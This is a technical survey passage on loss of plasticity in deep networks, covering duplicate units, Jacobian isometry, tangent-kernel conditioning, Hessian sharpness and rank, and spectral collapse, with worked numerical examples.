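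Dropout separates clones because it switches off one and not the other, which gives them different gradients. Adding noise to the gradients also separates them. Adding normalisation layers did not separate existing clones. Joudaki and colleagues suggest that weight decay might, but if every weight shrinks by the same fraction, totals that were equal stay equal. Weight decay could separate clones if it is included in the gradients that Adam averages, since clones with different individual weights would then receive different updates.

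Even rounding errors can be enough to make identical features become different. Blumenfeld and colleagues built a convolutional network in which all the features in a layer started out identical. When they made every calculation run in a fixed order, the network reached only 24.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Graphics processors normally add numbers in a varying order, which changes the last digits of the result. With this noise, the same network reached 95.4%, as good as with random initial weights. Joudaki and colleagues ran their experiments in a deterministic mode, which removes this noise, so their exact traps may be less stable on ordinary hardware.

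Escape was not always quick or certain in Blumenfeld and colleagues' experiments. The networks with identical features usually ran a few passes behind the others, and on some machines they stayed at chance level for an unpredictable time. Noise also has to travel through the network to be useful. In a second design, the experimenters initialised some or all of the 13 main layers to average all their inputs, which erases small differences between clones. The network reached 94% accuracy with one such layer, 45% with seven and 30% with all 13.

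How long near-clones stay together depends on the shape of the loss around the trap. If the loss rises when two clones move apart, gradient descent pushes them back together. If the loss falls, they separate, but slowly when the slope is slight. Joudaki and colleagues found that the traps they created were often unstable or had at least some escape directions.

The evidence that ordinary training reaches such traps is less exact than the theorem. Joudaki and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of 40 image tasks. They counted a unit as dead if it was silent on more than 95% of inputs, and two units as duplicates if the cosine between their outputs was above 0.95. But a unit that responds to 4% of inputs can still learn from them. The outputs of two units with a cosine of 0.95 can differ by about 32% of their size even after rescaling to equal length, so the units receive different gradients.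 Both counts rose as accuracy fell, which shows that the networks moved towards the traps but doesn't show that they reached them.

Joudaki and colleagues suggest that units freeze partly because of a conflict between diversity and trainability. Lowering a ReLU unit's offset makes it respond to fewer inputs, so its outputs overlap less with those of other units and the layer's features have a higher rank. But the unit also receives a gradient from fewer inputs, and if the offset is low enough, it receives none and is dead. They show mathematically that this trade-off exists for ReLU and tanh when inputs have a bell-shaped distribution, but not that training lowers offsets for this reason.

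Near-duplicates that arise in ordinary training seem to be reversible. Joudaki and colleagues trained a network on the regression problem with flipping input bits. Over 2.5 million examples, its rank fell and its error rose. They then switched to a method that regularly gives the least useful units new random incoming weights. Over the next 2.5 million examples, the rank recovered, the duplicates separated and the error fell. Dropout gave mixed results on this problem and sometimes did harm, although it had reliably separated artificial clones.

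## Spread in the Jacobian and the tangent kernel

A network can be badly conditioned even if each of its weight matrices is well conditioned, because activation functions and the way layers combine also matter. Two matrices that describe the whole network take these into account. The input-output Jacobian describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs, and the empirical tangent kernel describes how they respond to small changes in the weights. The kernel is more directly relevant to training, but much of the theory of good initialisation concerns the Jacobian.

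### How stretching compounds with depth

Each entry of the Jacobian is the derivative of one output with respect to one input. By the chain rule, the whole matrix is a product with two factors per layer:

J = D_L W_L × … × D₂ W₂ × D₁ W₁

Here W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix, and D₁ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of that layer's activation functions at the current input. For ReLU, each slope is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't, so the Jacobian depends on the input. For example, suppose a single ReLU layer has a weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). At the input (1, 1), both units are active, so the Jacobian equals the weight matrix and has singular values 3 and 1. At (1, −1), the second unit is inactive, so the Jacobian has rows (2, 1) and (0, 0) and singular values √5 and 0.

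Small differences in how much each layer stretches different directions can become large in a deep network. Suppose every layer scales one direction by 1.1 and another by 0.9. If the layers are aligned, so that the same direction always gets the larger factor, the ratio between the total scaling of the two directions is about 7.4 after 10 layers and about 23,000 after 50. If the larger factor instead alternates between the two directions, each pair of layers scales both by 0.99, and the ratio after 50 layers is 1. The singular values of the individual layers therefore don't determine those of the whole network.

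### Dynamical isometry

A network has dynamical isometry if all the singular values of its Jacobian are close to 1. Backpropagation then approximately preserves the lengths of error signals and the angles between them. The term comes from 2013 work on orthogonal initialisation. This initialisation gives exact isometry in networks without activation functions.

Xavier and Kaiming initialisation control only the average squared singular value, which they keep near 1. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) points out that getting each layer's average close to 1 may not even preserve the average for the whole network. For example, if each layer l from the second onward multiplies the average by 1 − 1/l, the factors approach 1, but their product after 100 layers is 0.01.

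*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* calculates the full spread of singular values for very wide random networks. With ReLU, even orthogonal weights can't produce isometry. About half the units are off, so half the directions vanish at each layer, and the weights have to stretch the rest by √2 to keep the average squared singular value at 1. The variance of the squared singular values then grows in proportion to depth. At 200 layers, the largest singular value is about 23.

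Tanh networks can get close to isometry if their weights are orthogonal and the inputs to their units are small, because tanh is nearly linear around zero. For a simplified tanh that is exactly linear between −1 and 1 and constant outside that range, staying close to isometry requires that at most about 1/L of the units saturate in a network of L layers. So these networks are well conditioned because they are almost linear, but too many linear units limit what a network can compute.

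Rosseau and colleagues combine isometry with nonlinearity in another way, using an activation function that takes units in pairs and outputs the larger number first. At almost every input, its Jacobian only reorders the numbers, so it preserves lengths. With orthogonal weights, every layer is then an exact isometry, but the network can compute complicated functions.

Isometry had a large effect on learning speed in the 2017 experiments. The researchers trained 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10, using the best step size for each type. All the networks began with an average squared singular value of 1, but the most isometric tanh networks learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. Those networks also differed in activation function, but another comparison used the same nearly linear tanh units throughout and changed only the initial weights. Orthogonal weights still did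 clearly better than ordinary random ones.

The same researchers followed the singular values during training. Networks that started close to isometry stayed close for some time. Those that started slightly away from it preserved it better later in training than those that started exactly at it, and they learned fastest. These networks trained on a single task, so the experiment does not show what would happen over a long sequence of tasks.

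### Two meanings of spread

Some researchers measure the spread of the Jacobian's singular values, and others the spread of its squared entries. These two measures can disagree completely, as three 4 × 4 matrices show. The first is the identity. The second is a scaled Hadamard matrix, with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), all divided by 2. The third has ½ in every position.

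| Matrix | Singular values | Squared entries |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1, 1, 1, 1 | four 1s and twelve 0s |
| Scaled Hadamard | 1, 1, 1, 1 | all ¼ |
| Every entry ½ | 2, 0, 0, 0 | all ¼ |

The identity and the Hadamard matrix are both isometries, but only the Hadamard matrix has equal squared entries. The matrix of halves also has equal squared entries, yet it maps three of the four directions to zero. Rotating the inputs or outputs can change a matrix's entries but not its singular values.

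*Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (Hanin, 2018) argues for looking at the Jacobian's entries because they directly affect the gradients of individual weights. The gradient for a weight is the activity entering it, times the slope of the unit it feeds, times a sum of loss derivatives weighted by entries of the Jacobian from that unit to the outputs. If those entries vary over several orders of magnitude, no single step size suits all the weights. Adam should partly compensate because it rescales each weight's step separately, but it can't separately rescale steps along directions that mix many weights.

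For random ReLU networks, Hanin proves that the variance of the squared entries grows exponentially with one number, the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden layers' widths:

β = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_(L−1)

The average squared entry is 1 divided by the number of inputs, whatever the depth. The variance of the squared entry is at least 2e^(β/2) − 1 times the square of that average. For 50 hidden layers of 10 units, β is 5 and the factor is about 23. For 50 layers of 1,000 units, β is 0.05 and the factor is about 1.05. One narrow layer can contribute most of β. Two layers of 50 units give a β of 0.04, while layers of 10 and 90 units give 0.11.

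Hanin proves that the variation within a single network also grows exponentially with β. If the entries varied only between random networks, a suitable step size for each network would solve the problem. In an experiment on MNIST, networks with a larger β took more passes through the data to reach 20% accuracy.

Low variance among the entries is a weaker condition than isometry. As a ReLU network of fixed depth gets wider, β goes to zero and Hanin's measure no longer indicates a problem, but the singular values remain spread out. His theorems also assume independent random weights and apply to one input at a time. Training makes the weights depend on one another, so the formula doesn't apply to a trained network, although the entries are still easy to measure.

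### Measuring the Jacobian of a trained network

Chung and colleagues measured the squared entries of the Jacobian in agents learning sequences of robot-arm tasks. They saved a batch of states that an agent encountered, computed the Jacobian for those states at regular checkpoints, and plotted the mean of the squared entries with the 5th and 95th percentiles. In the ordinary agent, a few entries became very large. This effect was weaker when a penalty kept the weight vectors perpendicular. The researchers suggest that the large entries may reflect a more difficult loss landscape, but this measurement alone can't show that these entries slow learning.

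The result depends on several choices besides the weights:

- **The saved inputs.** Different inputs put units on different parts of their activation functions. If an agent's behaviour changes, a batch from early in training may no longer represent what it encounters.
- **The units of measurement.** Recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres makes the input 100 times larger, its derivatives 100 times smaller and their squares 10,000 times smaller.
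- **The overall scale.** Doubling every output quadruples the gap between the percentiles without making the entries any less equal, so the ratio between percentiles is more informative than the gap.
- **The number of outputs.** A network with one output has a Jacobian with one row and therefore only one singular value. Its condition number is 1 however badly the network trains.

The robot arm's action is four numbers, so the Jacobian of the network that chooses it has at most four singular values, although the network's hidden layers have 64 units each. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* finds that in very wide networks with a fixed number of outputs, the variation among singular values disappears. A narrow spread can therefore come from the shape of the network, and is then weak evidence about its hidden layers.

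Depth is another reason for caution. The theory of isometry explains why random networks with hundreds of layers fail to train, but Chung and colleagues' networks have only two hidden layers and three weight matrices. If each layer multiplies one direction by 1.1 and another by 0.9, the ratio between them is only about 1.8 after three layers. If a network this shallow has a very uneven Jacobian, at least one layer must be very uneven itself, and examining the weights and activation slopes directly may be just as informative.

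*FIRE* (2026) takes this more direct approach and measures how far the weight matrices are from being isometries. For a square matrix, this measure is the sum of (σ² − 1)² over the singular values σ. Rosseau and colleagues use a similar quantity as a penalty. The measure requires no saved inputs, but it leaves out the activation slopes and combines the overall size of the singular values with how unequal they are. If a matrix's singular values all equal 2, each adds 9 to the sum, although the matrix's condition number is 1.

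### The empirical tangent kernel

Training changes weights and not inputs, so derivatives with respect to the weights give a more direct measure of trainability. For a network with one output, let gᵢ be the gradient of the output for input i with respect to all the weights. The empirical tangent kernel is the matrix of dot products between these gradients:

K[i, j] = gᵢ · gⱼ

If K[i, j] is large, a step that changes the output for input j also changes the output for input i. The kernel uses gradients of the output, not of the loss, so it doesn't depend on the targets.

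The kernel determines how much a small step of gradient descent reduces the loss. Let rᵢ be the residual, the output for input i minus its target, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared residuals. The gradient of the loss is then the sum of rⱼgⱼ over all inputs j, and a step changes the weights by −α times that sum. To first order, the output for input i changes by the dot product of gᵢ with the step, which is −α times the sum of K[i, j]rⱼ. Multiplying each of these changes by its residual and adding them up gives the change in the loss:

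decrease in loss ≈ α × rᵀ K r

Suppose two inputs have gradients of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9. The kernel has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. If both outputs are too high by 1, rᵀKr is 3.8. If one is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, it is 0.2. The loss is the same in both cases, but training reduces it 19 times as fast when the errors have the same sign.

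If the kernel stays fixed, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − αλ, as in the quadratic bowl, so the kernel's condition number plays the same role as the bowl's. In real networks the kernel changes during training, which can help training by making the network more responsive in the directions relevant to the current task. A badly conditioned kernel at the start of a task therefore predicts slow early progress more reliably than a poor final result.

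The kernel also shows why an isometric Jacobian is not enough. For one layer, the gradient is the outer product of the layer's input h and the output's sensitivity b to the units' pre-activations. The layer therefore contributes (hᵢ · hⱼ)(bᵢ · bⱼ) to K[i, j], and the full kernel is the sum of these contributions across layers. As Rosseau and colleagues point out, even if a later layer cancels a stretch in an earlier one, the stretch still distorts the h and b vectors in between.

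For example, take a network with two inputs, two outputs and no activation functions. Its first layer multiplies the two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and its second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. The product is the identity, so the Jacobian is isometric. But the kernel for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which has one row for each pair of input and output, has eigenvalues of 200, 100.01, 100.01 and 0.02, so its condition number is 10,000. If both layers were the identity, the network would compute the same function and all four eigenvalues would be 2.

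Isometry in every layer does not guarantee a well-conditioned kernel. With orthogonal weights and no activation functions, the kernel reflects the dot products between the inputs. Rosseau and colleagues assume that inputs are nearly perpendicular, as random vectors in many dimensions are. Images with non-negative pixels are much further from perpendicular, so even a perfectly isometric network can have a badly conditioned kernel on them. No network can have an ideal kernel on every dataset, because the kernel's rank can't exceed the number of weights.

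### Kernels of networks that have lost plasticity

In 2024, Lyle and colleagues compared the kernel of a newly initialised network with those of three networks that had become less trainable in different ways. Computing the kernel for a whole training set is expensive, so they used 64 inputs:

- One network had trained for only a few hundred steps on targets with a large average. Its kernel was close to a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank one.
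- A ReLU network had memorised a series of random labels and accumulated dead units. Its kernel had separate blocks of related inputs.
- A network with leaky ReLU had been through the same kind of training. It had a similar but less extreme pattern.

In all three, the off-diagonal entries were close to a low-rank matrix. The gradients of different inputs were also more alike than in the new network, and their lengths varied more. One would expect the blocks if only a few units still work, since inputs have similar gradients when they activate the same units and nearly perpendicular ones when they activate different units.

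A simple example shows how much the first pattern could slow learning. If 64 gradients have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.9, the kernel has one eigenvalue of 57.7 and 63 eigenvalues of 0.1, so its condition number is 577. A step size that removes the shared error in one step takes about 2,650 steps to reduce the differences in error between inputs to 1% of their initial size. This fits the earlier finding that networks trained on targets with a large average were slow to learn new ones.

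A fresh network's gradients also overlap, so it needs to be the baseline. For the output layer of a very wide random ReLU network, Wang and colleagues' calculation with perpendicular inputs implies a condition number of n + 1 for n inputs, or 65 for 64 inputs. The number of inputs also has to stay the same between measurements. At the same cosine of 0.9, going from 64 to 128 inputs raises the condition number from 577 to 1,153, even if the network hasn't changed.

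Lyle and colleagues argue that the kernel matters most when targets change. During one task, gradient descent may make the network responsive to that task's errors, but the next task's errors may lie in quite different directions. Their comparison includes only one network of each kind, so it can't show how common these patterns are or whether they cause the slow learning.

### Kernel conditioning over a sequence of tasks

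In 2026, Rosseau and colleagues tracked kernels over much longer training, including 1,000 successive rearrangements of the pixels in CIFAR-10. Networks that kept learning well also kept better-conditioned kernels and more even Jacobians. The same was broadly true of agents that cycled through small arcade games. In a preliminary test on a small transformer, the Jacobian also followed this pattern. But the methods that preserved the kernel also changed weight norms, rank and the number of dormant units, so these results don't show that preserving the kernel caused the networks to keep learning.

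Whether an eigenvalue is too small depends on the step size and the number of training steps. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* therefore counts only the eigenvalues large enough for gradient descent to remove most of the corresponding error in the steps available. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, for example, removing 99% of the error requires an eigenvalue of at least about 0.46. A high count doesn't guarantee progress, since Wang and colleagues' untrainable network has a high kernel rank but its error lies entirely in a direction where the kernel's eigenvalue is zero.

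On Permuted MNIST, this count fell together with training accuracy in a simplified ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units. The paper attributes both declines to earlier training. Rearranging the pixels can't be the reason, because applying the same rearrangement to every image leaves all the dot products between images unchanged. The paper proves that the kernel of an infinitely wide version of the network is unchanged too.

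This experiment uses a modified kernel that also includes the curvature of the classification loss with respect to the outputs. With two classes, that curvature shrinks as predictions become more confident, from 0.25 at a predicted probability of 50% to about 0.01 at 99%. As the paper defines it, the simplified network has fixed output weights, and each input activates a fixed set of units. The gradients of the outputs therefore don't depend on the weights being trained, so training can't damage the ordinary kernel. The decline must come mainly from increasingly confident predictions, which makes it weaker evidence of damaged features than it first appears.

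*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) argues that changing targets in reinforcement learning remove a guarantee that random initialisation provides. A large enough random network has a full-rank tangent kernel with probability 1, and proofs that gradient descent reaches zero training error rely on a well-conditioned initial kernel that stays stable. Those proofs don't cover an agent that faces new targets, because its weights are no longer random. Its kernel may still have full rank, but full rank is a weak guarantee because it allows eigenvalues that are almost zero.

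Measurements in agents are harder to interpret because the agent's behaviour affects which inputs go into the kernel. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked the kernel's effective rank in ten settings with changing tasks. In a simulated grid of rooms, the rank alternated with room size under every training method, because a random walk through the larger room produced fewer distinct views. In a simulated running robot, the rank depended mostly on the task, because large shifts in the observations saturated the tanh units.

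None of the neuroevolution methods, which improve networks by random variation and selection instead of backpropagation, reduced kernel rank. This is consistent with the idea that gradient descent does more damage than other ways of moving the weights. But selection favours networks that perform well on the current task, so it may also remove damaged networks that a random walk without selection would keep.

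## Curvature of the loss

The tangent kernel predicts the effect of one small step of gradient descent. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and therefore how large a step can safely be. Some researchers link loss of plasticity to a loss surface that has become too steeply curved, and others to one that has become flat in most directions. A single Hessian can have both properties, because the loss can curve steeply in a few directions and be flat in the rest.

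### Sharpness, condition number and rank

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It limits the step size of gradient descent, which must stay below 2/sharpness on a quadratic loss. The condition number determines how many steps gradient descent takes even at the best step size. A rank measure, such as the 99% rank, counts the directions with appreciable curvature.

Suppose a quadratic loss has 100 eigenvalues, all equal to 1. Raising one of them to 10,000 doesn't change the curvature in the other 99 directions. But that one eigenvalue now makes up 10,000/10,099, or 99.02%, of the total, so the 99% rank falls from 100 to 1. (The rank starts at 100 and not 99 if the chosen eigenvalues must make up more than 99% of the total.)

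| Eigenvalues | Sharpness | Condition number | 99% rank | Step size must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| One of 10,000, 99 of 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| One of 1, 99 of 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 2 |

The last row is the second row divided by 10,000. In the second row one direction has become much steeper, and in the last row 99 directions have become almost flat, but both rows have the same condition number and 99% rank. With a step size of 1 divided by the sharpness, gradient descent behaves identically on both losses. It removes the error in the steep direction in one step and takes about 46,000 steps to reduce the rest to 1% of its initial value. The two losses behave differently only if the step size stays at 1, which suited the original loss. Training then diverges on the second loss and is very slow on the last.

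A loss can become sharper while having fewer directions of curvature, as measured by the 99% rank. A fall in that rank means the eigenvalues have become more unequal, but only their sizes can show whether the large ones grew or the small ones shrank.

### Sharpness rises during ordinary training

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked sharpness in networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set. Sharpness kept rising as long as it was below the stability limit, apart from brief dips, mostly near the start. They call this rise progressive sharpening. In VGG, a convolutional image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. That would lower the largest stable step size from about 0.32 to 0.0009.

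With ordinary step sizes, sharpness reaches the limit during training. In a small tanh network trained with a step size of 0.01, the limit was 200. Once sharpness passed it, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, as they would on a quadratic. The swings grew, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then continued to fall, though unevenly, while sharpness hovered at or just above 200, whereas on a quadratic the weights would have diverged. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in another run, sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped near the new limit of 300.

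The two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x from the discussion of weight norms shows how the swings can limit sharpness. If the error is e = w₂w₁ − 1, a step of gradient descent with step size α changes w₁ by −αew₂ and w₂ by −αew₁, so it multiplies the difference w₁² − w₂² by 1 − α²e². Small errors barely affect this difference, but large swings in e shrink it. The weights become closer in size, so they approach a flatter minimum. Deep networks are much more complicated, but *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) models the average path of optimisers that oscillate in this way and accurately predicts the long-term course of training in small networks. The predictions get worse at very large step sizes and may fail for networks with ReLU.

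It is less clear why sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that influential earlier accounts assumed progressive sharpening without defining a mechanism. Sharpness rises whenever the direction that lowers the loss also leads towards higher curvature. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) connects this to how a network's features change as it learns. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), the rise is greater with more training data, deeper networks and larger batches. Sharpness also rises in large language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) applied a proxy for sharpness that takes little compute to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. The proxy fell quickly early in training, then rose throughout the rest of pretraining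 and the stage that followed.

### Why a sharper loss may not harm the next task

Sharpening is too common to be a sign of damage by itself. Networks keep learning at the edge of stability, and usually learn faster there. In one comparison by Cohen and colleagues, training took 3,700 steps with a step size small enough to avoid the edge and 1,000 with a larger one. Sharpness at the edge also depends mainly on the step size, so a network with a sharpness of 300 may simply have trained with smaller steps than one with a sharpness of 200.

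The Hessian also belongs to a particular loss, so it can change when the task changes even though the weights have not moved. For squared error and one output per input, it has two parts:

H = Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + Σ rᵢ∇²fᵢ

As in the tangent kernel, gᵢ is the gradient of the output for input i. The error on that input is rᵢ, and ∇²fᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. The first sum, called the Gauss–Newton part, has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the tangent kernel. Like the kernel, it stays the same if only the labels change, but new inputs can change it completely. The second sum is nearly zero once a network has fitted its data, and can become large again if new targets make the errors large.

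Sharpness that carries over to the next task may be useful if that task's errors lie along the steep direction. If they lie elsewhere, the steep direction limits the step size the network can use to correct them.

In classification, confident predictions reduce the curvature of the usual loss, cross-entropy. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness typically drops at the end of training for this reason, even while the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel keeps rising. If the labels then change, the network can start the new task where the curvature is low but the slope is steep. For example, if a two-class network gives 99% probability to what is now the wrong answer, the curvature with respect to its output is small, but the slope is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, so its first steps won't be slow. As the prediction moves through 50%, the curvature becomes about 25 times as large,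 so a step size that was safe at the start of the task may become too large.

Experiments that link sharpness to harm therefore need a comparison, such as Lyle and colleagues' random-walk control, in which sharpness also rose, though less than under gradient descent. Sharpness may still matter for fine-tuning. Language models usually train with a step size that decreases over time, which raises the limit of 2/α, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that estimated sharpness rose during pretraining in five models. The paper links this rise to how much a model's features change in later fine-tuning. Large changes in features can damage what a model has already learned, which is a different problem from being slow to learn something new.

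### Fewer curved directions at the start of a task

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, object that sharpness describes only the most sharply curved direction. They propose that networks lose plasticity because the Hessian loses directions of curvature, as measured by its 99% rank. They measure this rank before the network trains on each new task. The tasks are equally difficult on average, so a steady fall in rank from one task to the next must come from the weights.

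One experiment tested explanations other than curvature by training networks on 1,280 MNIST images with periodically shuffled labels. Networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU made more and more errors, while those with tanh or no activation function did not. None of the usual measures matched this pattern. For example, weight norms kept growing in the network with no activation function, which lost no plasticity, and feature rank fell in the tanh network, which still learned each new set of labels. When training continued through more label shuffles, the tanh network eventually lost plasticity too, and the rank of its Hessian fell while the rank of its features stayed constant.

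The main experiments used Permuted MNIST, random labels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a version of Continual ImageNet with 500 tasks. Hessian rank tended to fall as the error at the end of each task rose. Making networks wider and deeper delayed the loss of plasticity but did not prevent it. Leaky ReLU also delayed it, but those networks did not regain the directions of curvature they had lost.

In leaky ReLU networks, updates grew larger as learning got worse, so large updates are not a reliable sign that a network is learning well. The Hessian may also explain this pattern. At the start of a task, the gradients of leaky ReLU networks overlapped less with the few directions of high curvature than those of ReLU networks did, so their updates were spread over more directions, many with little curvature.

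In these results, Hessian rank and plasticity often fall together, but not always. In one of Baveja and colleagues' networks, trained with weight decay, Hessian rank stayed high while accuracy fell to chance. Lewandowski and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't establish why the rank falls.

### Estimating the rank from gradients

A Hessian has one row and one column for every weight. The MNIST networks in these experiments have about 335,000 weights and offsets, so each Hessian has about 112 billion entries. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid computing it by using the gradient of the loss on each of m examples:

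H ≈ Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ

Here dᵢ is the gradient for example i. This matrix, known as the empirical Fisher, is as large as the Hessian, but it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the m × m matrix of dot products dᵢ · dⱼ. With 256 examples, the smaller matrix has only 65,536 entries.

The approximation underestimates the number of curved directions because the gradients of m examples can span at most m dimensions. With 256 examples, the estimated rank can't exceed 256, even if the true Hessian has thousands of curved directions. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore divide the rank by its maximum and interpret only changes in this ratio.

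A more serious problem is that gradients measure slope, not curvature. The loss ½(w − 1)² has a curvature of 1 everywhere, but its gradient is zero at w = 1. An example that the network fits perfectly therefore adds nothing to the estimate. Under squared error, an example's loss gradient dᵢ is its error rᵢ times its output gradient gᵢ, so the estimate weights each example by its squared error. Suppose 100 examples have perpendicular output gradients of length 1. If every error is 1, the estimate has 100 eigenvalues of 1. If one error grows to 100, one eigenvalue becomes 10,000 and the estimated 99% rank falls from 100 to 1, although the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian has not changed.

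This is less of a danger in classification, where errors in probability can't exceed 1 and changing the random labels makes the network wrong about most examples. Lewandowski and colleagues also checked the estimate against the exact Hessian in a small network with three hidden layers of 32 units, using MNIST images compressed to 36 numbers. The estimate was accurate during the first few tasks, when plasticity was falling. It became less accurate later but still followed the overall trend.

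### Spectral collapse

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* applies the count already described for the tangent kernel, whose threshold depends on the training budget and not on a share of the total. A direction with eigenvalue λ is "fast" if K steps of size α multiply its error by at most some chosen number γ. In a network whose outputs are linear in its weights, this requires

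λ ≥ (1 − γ^(1/K)) / α ≈ −ln γ / (αK)

The number of fast directions is the ε-rank, where ε is the threshold on the right. For the 100 equal eigenvalues of 1, a step size of 1, a budget of 1,000 steps and a γ of 0.01 give a threshold of 0.0046, so all 100 directions are fast. If one eigenvalue rises to 10,000 and the step size stays at 1, the count is still 100, but training would diverge. A safe step size of 0.0001 raises the threshold to 46, which leaves only one fast direction. The ε-rank therefore makes explicit, as the 99% rank does not, that one steep direction can force a step size too small for the others.

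The paper derives a condition for successful training. After K steps, at least a fraction γ of the error's length in the slow directions remains. If training must reduce the loss to v or less, then

γ × (length of the initial error in slow directions) ≤ √(2v)

For example, suppose the sum of squared errors starts at 100 and has to fall to 1 or less. With γ = 0.5, at least a quarter of the squared error in the slow directions remains at the end, so those directions can account for at most 4 of the initial 100. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for success. Training can still succeed with few fast directions if the error happens to lie in them.

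The condition is also weak when γ is 0.001, the value the researchers used to count directions in their simplified network on Permuted MNIST. At that value, only a millionth of the squared error in the slow directions might remain, and all 100 units in the example could lie in those directions without violating the condition. The theory explains why small eigenvalues can prevent learning, but the evidence linking the ε-rank to accuracy is still only experimental.

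Those experiments covered 800 tasks of Permuted MNIST, 2,000 tasks of Continual ImageNet, 20 stages of CIFAR-100, each adding five classes, and Slippery Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot must adapt to changes in friction. The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds, or ten for Continual ImageNet. They estimated the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which doesn't require computing the whole matrix.

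In one ordinary network on Continual ImageNet, the Hessian had a broad range of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50. By task 300, all but a few isolated ones had collapsed towards zero. Across tasks, a higher ε-rank at the start went with higher test accuracy at the end, though test accuracy partly reflects generalisation. A network that fails one task also starts the next with the same weights, so the collapse could be a result of earlier failures as well as a cause of later ones.

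The relation was weaker on incremental CIFAR-100. It was not clearly positive over all 20 stages, though it was clearer over the first ten. The paper gives two reasons. First, later stages have more classes but the same training budget, so they are harder even for a fresh network. Second, the data become more familiar, since half of the classes are new at the second stage but only 5% are new at the twentieth. The Hessian at the start of the last stage is therefore close to the Hessian of a network that has just finished training, and that Hessian normally has low rank. The paper concludes that ε-rank is not an accurate measure of spectral collapse in this setting. This limitation matters because data outside the laboratory often resemble what a network has already seen.

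The proposed remedy, L2-ER, adds two terms to the training objective:

loss + λ × (sum of squared weights) − β × (effective rank of the features)

Here λ and β set the strength of each term. The rank term relies on an approximation that splits each layer's curvature into two matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the error signals passing back through it. The rank of the approximated curvature is the product of the two matrices' ranks. If the inputs span 50 dimensions and the error signals span 10, the curvature has rank 500, and doubling the number of input dimensions doubles that rank.

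The argument for the other term, a penalty of λ times the squared weights, is less convincing. The penalty adds 2λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which can make it full rank, but this extra curvature pulls the weights towards zero whatever the task. With the penalty included, a network whose weights and biases are all zero would have a full-rank Hessian, yet gradient descent could never change its weights. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving any penalty out of the loss when they measure rank.

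L2-ER maintained performance in all four settings. Penalising the weights alone worked in most of them but failed on Continual ImageNet, and networks trained with only the term that encourages high feature rank lost plasticity in all four. Methods that preserved plasticity, including some designed for other purposes, also kept a broad range of eigenvalues. These methods changed much else about the networks, so the results are stronger evidence that spectral collapse is a common sign of lost plasticity than that it is the single cause.

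### A policy that becomes less random

In reinforcement learning, the Hessian can collapse without any change in the weights that process an agent's observations. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. The network outputs an average action μ for each situation, and the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ. Training adjusts σ along with the network's weights, and σ usually shrinks as the agent settles on a way of doing the task.

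PPO's objective depends on the probability of each action. If an action a is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithm of its probability is −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a term that doesn't depend on μ. The curvature of this logarithm with respect to μ has size 1/σ², so reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 makes the curvature 100 times as large, even if every weight in the network stays the same.

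For one action with n components, the Hessian with respect to the network's weights is proportional to

G/σ² + R/σ, where G = Jᵀ(ξξᵀ − I)J

J is the matrix of derivatives of the average action with respect to the weights, ξ is the noise divided by σ, and R contains second derivatives of the average action. Because J has n rows, G has rank at most n, and the corresponding sum over a batch of N actions has rank at most n × N. As σ approaches zero, this sum grows faster than the rest of the Hessian, and the Hessian's 99% rank ends up no higher than n × N. As in the example with 100 eigenvalues, the 99% rank can fall because some eigenvalues grow much faster than the others, without any curvature disappearing.

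The bound restricts the rank only if n × N is smaller than the number of weights. In Grieco and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, each action has 7 components and each batch contains 24,576 actions, so the bound is 172,032. The policy network has only about 6,700 weights, so the theorem doesn't show that its Hessian has low rank.

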